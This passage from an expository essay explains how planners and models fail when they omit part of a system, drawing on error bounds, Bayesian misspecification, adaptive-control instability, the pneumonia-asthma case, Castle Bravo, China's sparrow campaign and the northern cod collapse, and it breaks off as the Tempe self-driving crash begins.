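If a model's estimated value for one policy is higher than for another by more than ε, but the other policy is actually better by more than ε, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. The discounted version of Lobel and Parr's bound limits the error on each policy to h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), where h is the effective horizon. If this limit is at most ε, such a reversal is impossible. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula.

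| Largest error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |

For ε = 1, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. The requirement is less strict if the tolerated margin grows with the horizon. With a margin of 10% of the largest possible total, the safe horizon is 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001.

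Even within the safe horizon, the real loss can exceed ε. Under the definition, a reversal counts only if both margins are larger than ε, so a model that assigns a slightly higher value to a much worse policy still passes. The planner can lose at most 2ε, by the same doubling as before.

The bottom row of the table matters most for omissions, because δ is a maximum. A model that is right about almost everything but completely wrong about the result of one action in one state has δ = 1. Dennett's robot R1 had such a model. It predicted with certainty that the bomb would stay in the room when the wagon moved, but the bomb was certain to move with the wagon. R1's safe horizon for ε = 1 was therefore two steps, however good its other predictions were.

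The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and it can be far too strict. For example, R1's model would also have δ = 1 if its only mistake were the colour of the walls. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared three imperfect models with the true one in a three-state example with an effective horizon of 10, using policies that differ in a single probability.

| Largest error δ | Largest reversal found | Largest reversal the bound allows |
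|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.64 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.81 | 0.7 | 8.8 |

The model with the largest δ produced a much smaller reversal than the one with δ = 0.64. The bound is still the best possible given only δ, because for any δ there are environments that reach it.

Using the formula also requires knowing δ, which depends on how the real environment behaves. If an action succeeds 300 times in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.01. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 successes in a row, and the planner would need this evidence for every action in every state. For an action nobody has tried, δ could be 1.

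The theory also doesn't deal directly with missing variables. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which the planner observes the full state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave partly observed problems to future work. The theory also assumes that the model and the world have the same states, which isn't true of a sprinkler model that omits the well's level. An engineer could add the level to the description of the world and treat the controller's model as predicting the same result at every level. But if the pump delivers nothing when the well is dry, δ is 1.

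When a model is inaccurate, it seems sensible to plan less far ahead. This agrees with a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues that planners with little data should use shorter horizons. But a planner with a shorter horizon can miss harm that comes late. For example, a sprinkler planner that looks only one week ahead won't account for the well running dry in the third week.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

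Developers usually judge models by their average error, which has the opposite weakness to δ. The average can be low even when the model is wrong about the one thing a plan depends on. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this by moving errors from one part of a model to another while keeping the total error nearly constant.

Their environment is an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent has 60 moves to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a coloured light and a wandering object. In the main experiment, the planner compared all 256 possible four-move sequences, carried out the first move of the best one and then planned again.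 The researchers made 48 models by adding random noise to a perfect model's predictions, in varying amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers.

| Noise added to | Total error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 97% |
| Distractions only | 0.151 | 97% |
| Mostly the relevant numbers | 0.152 | 37% |
| Distractions only, much larger | 1.864 | 97% |

Two models with nearly the same total error differed by 60 percentage points in success rate, and a model with twelve times as much error as either did as well as the perfect model. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was −0.32. The correlation was −0.98 when the researchers counted only error on the six relevant numbers, which they call decision-relevant prediction error.

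That second correlation is strong partly because the planner reads only the relevant numbers, so noise elsewhere cannot affect it. Wang, Fan and Huang acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition. Their contribution is to measure how badly the usual score can mislead. Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm in their tests. The planner rounds positions to the nearest square, so success stayed at 97% until the noise was large enough to push predictions into the wrong square. Looking more moves ahead made this more likely, since errors accumulate along each imagined path.

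Which of a model's errors matter depends on the task. In the first task, the coloured light meant nothing, and an agent using a model with noise on the light succeeded 97% of the time. In a second task, the light indicated which of two squares was the goal, and the other square was a hazard that ended the game. With the same model, the agent succeeded 82% of the time and walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 games. With a model that had noise on a different signal, irrelevant to both tasks, the agent succeeded 97% of the time in both, although that model's total error was slightly higher (0.333 against 0.310). Testing both models on the first task alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either.

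The experiment closest to a real omission used a neural network that learned from 12,000 random moves. An agent moving at random rarely finds the key, so the network never learned that reaching the key means carrying it. The planner treats the agent as carrying the key when the network's prediction is above 0.5, but at the moment of pickup the network predicted 0.19. Every plan that went through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on the carrying variable was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on better data, with which the agent could usually do the task. Pickups were so rare in the test data that errors on them barely raised the average.

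Decision-relevant error is also an average, so it does not solve this problem. Among seven trained networks, the one with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. It had learned to predict only the relevant numbers, and its predictions drifted into situations unlike its training data. Using the measure also requires knowing in advance what is relevant. When Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate relevance from data, about 40% of the weight fell on the distractions. The experiments also used a twelve-number grid, which is much simpler than a robot's camera images. They give good reason to distrust a low average error, but they don't provide an alternative measure for someone who doesn't know what the model has left out.

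### A controller that learned its way into instability

Control engineers met a version of this problem in the early 1980s. A controller adjusts an input, such as the voltage to a motor, to make an output, such as the motor's speed, follow a target. An adaptive controller also adjusts its own settings as it runs, so engineers don't need to know the motor's properties in advance. Theorists had proved that certain adaptive controllers would always remain stable. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), a report from MIT, pointed out that these proofs assumed the designer knew the system's order, which is roughly the number of separate lags in its response. Real machines always have fast responses that the model omits, such as the flexing of a shaft.

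Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that such omissions could make these controllers unstable. In the standard version of their example, the controller assumes a first-order system, one that moves smoothly towards its new value with a single lag. Its main response is indeed of this kind, with a time constant of one second. The true system also has a fast part that reacts about fifteen times more quickly. In the usual notation of control theory, where s stands for the rate of change, the two are

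Model: 2 / (s + 1)

True system: [2 / (s + 1)] × [229 / (s² + 30s + 229)]

For slow changes, the extra factor is almost exactly 1, so the first-order model is very accurate. In that model, any feedback gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error) is stable, and a higher gain makes the system respond faster. In the true system, however, the lags together delay an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles per second by half a cycle, so each correction pushes the wrong way. A standard stability calculation shows that these oscillations grow without limit when the gain is above about 17.

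A gain of 1 is enough to meet the target in the example, so the controller has a wide margin at first. But it adjusts its gain in response to the remaining error, so if a small disturbance keeps the output away from the target, the gain can keep climbing. This would do no harm in the first-order model, but in the real system the gain eventually passes 17 and the system begins to oscillate violently. Rohrs and colleagues found that a steady disturbance could cause this, and so could target signals that oscillate at particular frequencies. They concluded that engineers could not rely on the published algorithms for systems with unmodelled dynamics.

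The model's error was negligible at the controller's initial settings, but adaptation raised the gain until the real system became unstable, which the model could not predict. An engineer who measured the model's accuracy during the first minutes of operation would have found little wrong. Learning for longer would not have corrected the mistake, because adaptation could change only the settings of a first-order controller, and no first-order system becomes unstable at high gain.

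The paper caused a long argument. The journal's editor noted that control engineers had been discussing it for years before publication, and followed it with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Some theorists agreed that the old proofs were fragile. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) observed that omitting tiny time constants could destroy the mathematical property the proofs relied on, and that even slow adaptation could become unstable.

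Defenders of adaptive control replied mainly by changing the algorithms. One remedy stops the adjustment when the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it, another continually pulls the settings back towards safe values, and a third keeps them within fixed limits. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* describes a later controller that stabilises the system in the original example and follows an oscillating target, despite the fast dynamics missing from its model. In a history of the field, the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes adaptive control as widely used in industry, with renewed interest from aerospace.

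According to an MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, theorists laid the foundations of robust adaptive control in the early 1980s, but stability margins that engineers could calculate and use remained an open problem. The thesis offers a solution for a class of linear systems whose states can be measured. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that limiting how far the controller's settings can move makes control of the same kind of system robust.

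These replies show that a controller can be safe without a complete model. But a limit on the settings helps only if it rules out the unstable ones. Capping the gain at 10 would keep the system in the example stable. If the omitted part reacted three times more slowly, the system would become unstable at a gain of about 7, so the same cap would be too high. The first-order model can't be used to choose the cap, because in that model the system stays stable however high the gain is.

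## Why can a planner be confident when it is wrong?

Many planners represent their own uncertainty by assigning probabilities to several candidate models or attaching a range to each forecast. The range reflects how much the candidate models disagree and how much randomness they predict, so a serious gap in the models often doesn't widen it. If all of them leave out the same system, the planner can't learn about that system from how much they disagree.

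### What more data does when every model is wrong

The standard way to assign probabilities to models is Bayesian updating. The planner starts with a prior probability for each model and revises it as data come in:

new probability of a model ∝ prior probability × probability the model gave to the data

The planner then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. If the true model is in the model class, a condition called realisability, the posterior normally concentrates on that model as data accumulate. Realisability also matters for worst-case planning.

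Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no model in the class is correct, the posterior still narrows, under certain conditions, to the models closest to the truth. These are the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average difference between the logarithm of an observation's true probability and the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer model classes. The posterior narrows even if the closest model is far from the truth.

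Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with a coin. The planner considers only two models, one where the coin lands heads 20% of the time and one where it does so 80% of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Suppose the coin really lands heads 60% of the time. A typical run of 100 tosses has 60 heads and 40 tails, which puts the odds in favour of the 80% model at 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one.

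The planner is now almost certain of something false, even though the data fit the 80% model very badly. A coin that landed heads 80% of the time would produce 60 or fewer heads in 100 tosses only about four times in a million. But Bayes's rule only compares the candidate models with each other, and the 20% model fits the data even worse, so the 80% model gets nearly all the probability.

If the coin is fair, the two models are equally wrong, but the planner often becomes nearly certain of one of them by chance. Heads and tails differ by at least 10 in more than a third of all runs of 100 tosses, which gives odds of at least a million to one in favor of one model. With more tosses, the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the planner goes from near-certainty in one model to near-certainty in the other. Berk also found that the posterior need not converge when several models remain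 in contention.

### When updating misses even the best available model

Grünwald and van Ommen found that when none of the candidate models is correct, Bayesian updating can fail to lead a planner to even the closest one, at least for a long time.

In one simple experiment, the task was to fit a curve to scattered points. The candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed that the points scatter equally widely everywhere. In reality, about half the points lay exactly at the origin, with no scatter, and the rest scattered around a flat line at zero. That flat line was the simplest of the candidates. Yet after 100 points, the posterior gave substantial weight to complicated curves, and its predictions were poor.

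The main experiment used up to 50 explanatory variables, of which four mattered. Over the first 100 observations, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best model. The method was also overconfident, since its errors were larger than it predicted. With 100 variables instead of 50, its predictions took longer to recover. When the assumption about scatter was correct, the extra variables did no harm.

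The problem arises because a Bayesian forecast is a weighted average over models, and an average of bad models can forecast the data better than the best single model. Here, complicated curves that agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere can together imitate uneven scatter, which no single model can do. Updating therefore favors the blend, even though it is worse at predicting where the next point will be on average.

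As a repair, Grünwald and van Ommen propose learning more slowly. They raise the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

new probability of a model ∝ prior probability × (probability the model gave to the data)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the planner never learns. In the 60% coin example, η = ½ would reduce the odds from a trillion to one to a million to one. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it forecasts each observation from the earlier ones and adds up the penalties for bad forecasts, then picks the η with the lowest total. Each penalty is an average over individual models drawn from the posterior, so bad models raise the total even when their blended forecast is good. In the curve-fitting experiment, it chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the assumption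 about scatter was wrong, and in the main experiment it did only slightly worse when the assumption was right.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen" and say the phenomenon needs further study in real data. SafeBayes is also designed to find only the best model in the class, so if every model of the garden omits the well, it will at best find the most accurate of those models.

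### A thousand days without a failure

A planner's probabilities can be right about the past but badly wrong about the plan. Suppose a chemical plant has run for 1,000 days without a failure. The planner's model has one unknown, a constant daily risk of failure, and before seeing any data the planner considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After n days without a failure, it estimates the risk as 1/(n + 2) and is 95% sure that the risk is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). After 1,000 days, the estimate is about 0.1% and the upper bound is about 0.3%.

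The plant's record is due to a backup cooling pump that the model omits. The model does include the cost of the electricity the pump uses, so the planner cuts power to the pump's circuit to save money. The true risk of failure then rises to 20% a day.

| Days without a failure | Estimated daily risk | 95% upper limit | True daily risk under the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 20% |
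| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.030% | 20% |

A longer record makes the planner more confident in the new plan without making the plan safer. A planner with a 1,000-day record predicts a 2.9% chance of at least one failure in the next 30 days, when the true chance is 99.9%.

The planner did not rule out a risk of 20% at the start, but after 1,000 good days it assigns a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁷ to a risk that high. This is reasonable for the plant with its pump running. The mistake is to assume that the risk is the same when the pump is off, and the model includes no probability that this assumption is wrong.

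Experience corrects the mistake slowly. Suppose the failures are minor and the plant keeps operating with the pump off. About six failures occur in the next 30 days, but the planner averages those days with the 1,000 earlier ones, so its estimate of the failure rate rises only to 0.7%.

Adding one variable would change the forecast and make the planner's uncertainty explicit, without any new data. If the planner gave the plant two risks, one with the pump and one without, and again considered all values equally likely, the 1,000 days would provide no information about the risk without the pump. Its estimate of that risk would stay at 50%, with a 95% range from 2.5% to 97.5%. This estimate comes only from the prior and is too high, but it would be enough to stop the plan.

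### Patients who seemed safer than they were

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an error of this kind from a medical project in the mid-1990s. Researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program, which learned simple rules, predicted that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

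Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Intensive care played the same part as the cooling pump. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

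Testing the model on more patients would not have revealed the problem. Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients, about 30% of them set aside for testing. Their model also learned the asthma pattern, and it was the most accurate of the five they compared. It gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived about 86% of the time. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma went with a lower chance of death for them too.

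Nobody was harmed, because the project's researchers noticed the rule and asked doctors about it. They also decided not to use their neural networks, even though they were the most accurate models available at the time, because they could correct them for asthma but could not inspect them for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect two such patterns in their own model, which assigns lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

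Recording each patient's treatment would help only if some asthmatics had gone without intensive care. If all of them received it, the data cannot show how they would do at home. An experiment could show this, but Caruana and colleagues note that withholding or randomising care is usually unethical.

### When people respond to the plan

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described a related problem with how economists used past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the patterns in such data depend on people's decisions, which depend on the policy in force. If the policy changes, people may decide differently, and the patterns may disappear. Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had made similar arguments decades earlier, but the argument became known as the Lucas critique.

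The usual example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is really 5% minus half the difference between actual and expected inflation. For years people expect inflation of 2%. Actual inflation varies a little around that figure, and the records fit a formula in which unemployment is 6% minus half of inflation. A planner using this formula raises inflation to 6% to bring unemployment down to 3%. This works at first. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation remains higher than before.

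The first results match the planner's model because people need time to adjust. The planner would not have found the error in past data either, since people's expectations did not change under the old policy. The garden's records had the same gap, because nobody had yet competed with the neighbour for water.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want, the technology they have and the limits on their resources, and to derive their responses to policy from these. He reasoned that these change less than behaviour does when policy changes. Such a model can predict behaviour that is not in the records. But a model of people's motives can have gaps too, and the critique does not provide an estimate of how large the response to any particular policy will be.

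### Why agreement between models can mislead

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see how much their predictions differ. The models may start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. Their predictions often differ in situations unlike the training data, which is a useful warning. But these differences can come only from things that vary between the models.

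Suppose each member's error has two parts, a shared part with standard deviation s and an individual part with standard deviation d. Averaging k members gives an error with standard deviation

√(s² + d²/k)

Adding members reduces only the individual part of the error. With ten members, s = 3 and d = 1, the average is typically off by about 3.0. The spread among the members reflects only d, so a planner that relied on the spread would estimate the error at about 0.3. With a thousand members, it would estimate 0.03, but the actual error would still be about 3.

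Quite different methods can fail to detect the same omission, as the pneumonia data show. According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner, a logistic regression from the original project and their own newer model all associated asthma with lower risk. They trained the newer model with 100 rounds of bagging, which fits a model repeatedly to random samples of the data. Resampling changes which patients the model learns from but does not show how asthmatics would fare without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues infer that the neural networks had also learned the pattern, but don't report checking.

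This is one case, and all the models were trained on records of the same hospital practices. An ensemble whose members had different sources of information could do better. In the chemical plant, for example, if one member had a variable for the pump, its forecasts would differ sharply from the rest. But somebody would have to include that variable, and if the planner averaged the forecasts, the wrong ones might still outweigh the only correct one.

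### Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Since no probability inside a model covers the model's own failure, a planner has to add one from outside. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation for very unlikely catastrophes. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they argue, the result is the probability of the disaster given that the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

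P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Here ¬A means that the argument is flawed. A safety report supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose a model's estimate of the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and a one in 100 chance of the disaster if it is. The possibility that the model is wrong then adds one in 100,000 to the chance of disaster, so the overall chance is about 10,000 times the model's estimate.

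| Chance that the model is wrong | Chance of disaster if it is wrong | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 910 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last three rows, changing the model's own figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the totals. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper that discusses the argument, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level the first term is negligible, so the real probability depends on the chance of a mistake and what would follow from it.

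Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where a flaw can occur. The calculation may be wrong, as when a Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric ones. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without accounting for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. Or the theory may be sound but the model built from it may leave something out, as in their example of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo.

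### Castle Bravo

The United States detonated the Castle Bravo device at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the best guess beforehand was 6 megatons, with an estimated range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost double the top of the range.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40% was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the designers were counting on it to produce more fuel for the explosion. They neglected a reaction in which fast neutrons split the other form, lithium-7. Ord and colleagues write that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy, and that the designers understood the theory but had modelled the reactions too narrowly. In the terms used earlier, lithium-7 was a known part of the bomb with a missing effect.

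Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, report that about 665 islanders received excessive doses and that three atolls had to be evacuated. Fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb estimated its yield at 4 to 8 megatons, which suggests that they knew their calculation was uncertain. But they left out the lithium-7 reaction, so their range did not account for the energy it released. Castle Bravo is evidence that experts can make such an omission even in physics and with lives at stake. Ord and colleagues chose this case because the prediction failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

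### Where the outside numbers come from

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so the dispute is over the two numbers that cannot be derived from the model. To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues look at how often people make mistakes in comparable work. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but one statistical estimate is that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

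Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory took around 30 steps to arrive at a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction in 2005, after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected estimate was still very low, below one in a trillion per year.

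These rates give a rough idea of how often careful people make mistakes, but error rates from drug charts may not apply to particle physics. The rates also count different things. Many errors leave a conclusion intact, as the one in the collider's safety case apparently did. If "flawed" means containing any error, then P(¬A) is large and P(X | ¬A) is small. If it means missing something that could cause the disaster, P(¬A) is small and P(X | ¬A) is larger. Either definition works, but combining P(¬A) from the first with P(X | ¬A) from the second would greatly exaggerate the risk.

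The chance of disaster given a flaw is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have "very little idea" what it is. They ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, a larger machine near Geneva that critics feared might create a black hole, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. A disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, so its probability must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

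This shifts the burden of proof without showing that the risk was that high. When an argument fails, it makes sense to return to what we would have believed without it. For many proposed disasters, that is a very low probability, because nobody has found a plausible way for them to happen. I think 1% is far too high a default for the destruction of the Earth, though it may be reasonable for an accident at a chemical plant.

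Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. One is that a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated. That is true for moderate estimates, but if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Another objection is that the doubt can never be removed, because no argument is certain. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The benefit depends on independence, as it does in an ensemble. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the arguments share a flaw, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 10,000, however many arguments with the same flaw are added.

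Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. The same reasoning limits how much the formula can help a planner, because an equal allowance for every plan, like a shared error, leaves the ranking unchanged. The planner therefore needs grounds for giving some plans a larger allowance than others.

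Suppose records from similar chemical plants show that one in twenty changes to the power supply disabled some protection that nobody had listed, and that failures then occurred at a rate of 20% a day. The estimated risk of cutting the circuit becomes 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1% a day, while the risk of leaving it alone stays near 0.1%. The planner would need a much larger saving to justify cutting the circuit, even though its model still omits the pump.

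## What harm has been done by plans that left a system out?

The power cut at the chemical plant is an invented example, but governments and companies have carried out plans with the same flaw. China's government tried to wipe out sparrows to save grain, and Canada's government set fishing quotas based on a mistaken count of its cod. In two other cases, a self-driving car's software made the plan. Other things also went wrong in all four cases, so the gap in the model doesn't fully explain any of them.

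### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955, while China's leaders were drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain. Mao put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Killing sparrows was meant to increase the harvest by saving the grain they ate, but this reasoning left out the insects that sparrows also eat. According to *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025), insects make up as much as 70–80% of the diet of fledglings.

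Large-scale killing of sparrows began in 1958. People smashed nests and eggs, shot at the birds with slingshots, and banged pots to keep them from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. About two billion sparrows died in two years. Reports from 1959 describe insect outbreaks across the countryside and city trees stripped of their leaves.

Scientists had warned that this could happen. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import new birds. Zhu asked for more research before anyone decided whether sparrows did more harm than good. The government went ahead, and in 1960, after the first bad harvests, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin still claimed that yields were growing steadily and that the campaign had clearly succeeded. Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests that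 March, after the Chinese Academy of Sciences had sent him detailed figures on what sparrows eat. China then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues had difficulty confirming the purchase.

Between 1959 and 1961 an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people died in the Great Famine. Historians had long suspected that the sparrow campaign contributed, and Frank and colleagues tried to measure by how much. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they estimated how well each county suited the birds, using modern sightings together with data on climate, soil and elevation. They took harvest figures for 610 rural counties from local histories compiled in the 1990s, when officials had less reason to exaggerate. In simplified form, their equation is

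harvest in county c and year t = county effect + year effect + βₜ × (sparrow suitability of c) + error

The county effect absorbs lasting differences such as soil quality, and the year effect absorbs anything that affected the whole country equally. βₜ then measures how harvests in counties that suited sparrows changed relative to those in other counties, compared with 1957. If the campaign did damage, βₜ should not decline before 1958 and should then fall.

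Between 1958 and 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an additional 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, increased more in the counties that suited sparrows. This suggests that insects caused the losses, since a drought or a labour shortage would probably have hurt all three crops. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the government also began to let farmers grow sweet potatoes for themselves after 1960. Frank and colleagues also couldn't check the insects directly, because no systematic records of outbreaks exist.

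These estimates imply that killing the sparrows caused about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine and nearly two million deaths, 6.5% of the total. These national figures are less certain than the comparison between counties because they assume that a county with a suitability score of zero lost nothing and that losses rise in proportion to the score. The estimated effect on deaths also depends on how one measures it. In 1960, the worst year, counties with above-median suitability had 13 more deaths per 1,000 people than the others. Averaged over 1958–1961, the difference is about 5 per 1,000, but the estimate based on the continuous score is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

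The main rival explanation is politics. Until 1961, the state requisitioned more grain from counties that suited sparrows, even while harvests were falling. Frank and colleagues think this was probably because officials expected these counties to have more grain once the sparrows were gone. If so, the same false prediction led to both smaller harvests and larger requisitions. The researchers doubt that the loss of the sparrows alone would have caused all these deaths. Other policies, including the forced merging of farms into communes, also cut production. VoxDev, in a summary of the study, blames both a failure to anticipate second-order effects and a style of government that overrode scientific advice.

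The plan's omission of insects explains why harvests fell further where sparrows had been common, but not why Mao ignored people who told him about the insects. Once he accepted the point, he changed the plan but kept its goal, which suggests that the gap was in the model rather than the objective. This isn't a clean test, though, because by then he could also see the damage.

### The collapse of the northern cod

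Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches, mostly by foreign trawlers, peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and then fell sharply. In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 nautical miles from the coast and set out to rebuild the stock. It planned to catch about a fifth of the fish each year, a share meant to support a large industry and leave enough cod to breed.

To set a quota this way, scientists had to know how many fish there were. One of their main measures was the catch rate, the weight of fish that commercial trawlers caught per hour. In the model, the catch rate was proportional to the stock, so a steady or rising rate implied a healthy population.

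That would have been reasonable if trawlers fished at random, but their crews looked for fish. As the cod became scarcer, the survivors gathered in dense shoals, which crews found with improving equipment. Suppose a stock falls from 1,000 tonnes to 200 over ten years, while the remaining shoals stay as dense as ever and better equipment raises the catch rate by 3% a year.

| | Start | Ten years later |
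|---|---|---|
| Actual stock (tonnes) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Catch rate (start = 100) | 100 | 134 |
| Stock inferred from the catch rate (tonnes) | 1,000 | 1,344 |
| Quota of one fifth (tonnes) | 200 | 269 |

The quota is now larger than the entire stock, although every measurement was accurate and the rule was cautious. The figures are invented and exaggerate what happened off Newfoundland. There, in addition to the catch rate, there was evidence from government vessels that surveyed the stock by trawling at random locations, which avoids this bias, but their results varied widely from year to year.

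Evidence from the inshore fishery also contradicted the official estimates of the stock. Inshore fishers used traps fixed near the coast, which can't follow the fish, and their catches declined during the 1980s. In 1986 biologists working for an association of these fishers argued that the official estimates were too high. In 1989 government scientists also found that they had been overestimating the stock for years, and that the fleet had been taking far more than the intended share. They advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes for that year, but the government set it at 235,000.

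On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery. By common estimates the stock had fallen to around 1% of its earlier size, and roughly 30,000 people lost their work. The government did not end the moratorium until 2024, when it allowed a commercial catch of 18,000 tonnes.

The faulty model best explains the years before 1989, when quotas that looked moderate were too high. After that, scientists had corrected much of the error, and fear of unemployment better explains what the government did. Unusually cold water around 1990 may also have contributed. The biologists Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing alone could explain the collapse, but other researchers have given the environment more weight.

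### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a system that followed a mapped route, tried to drive smoothly, and changed its plan if it predicted that something would cross the car's path.

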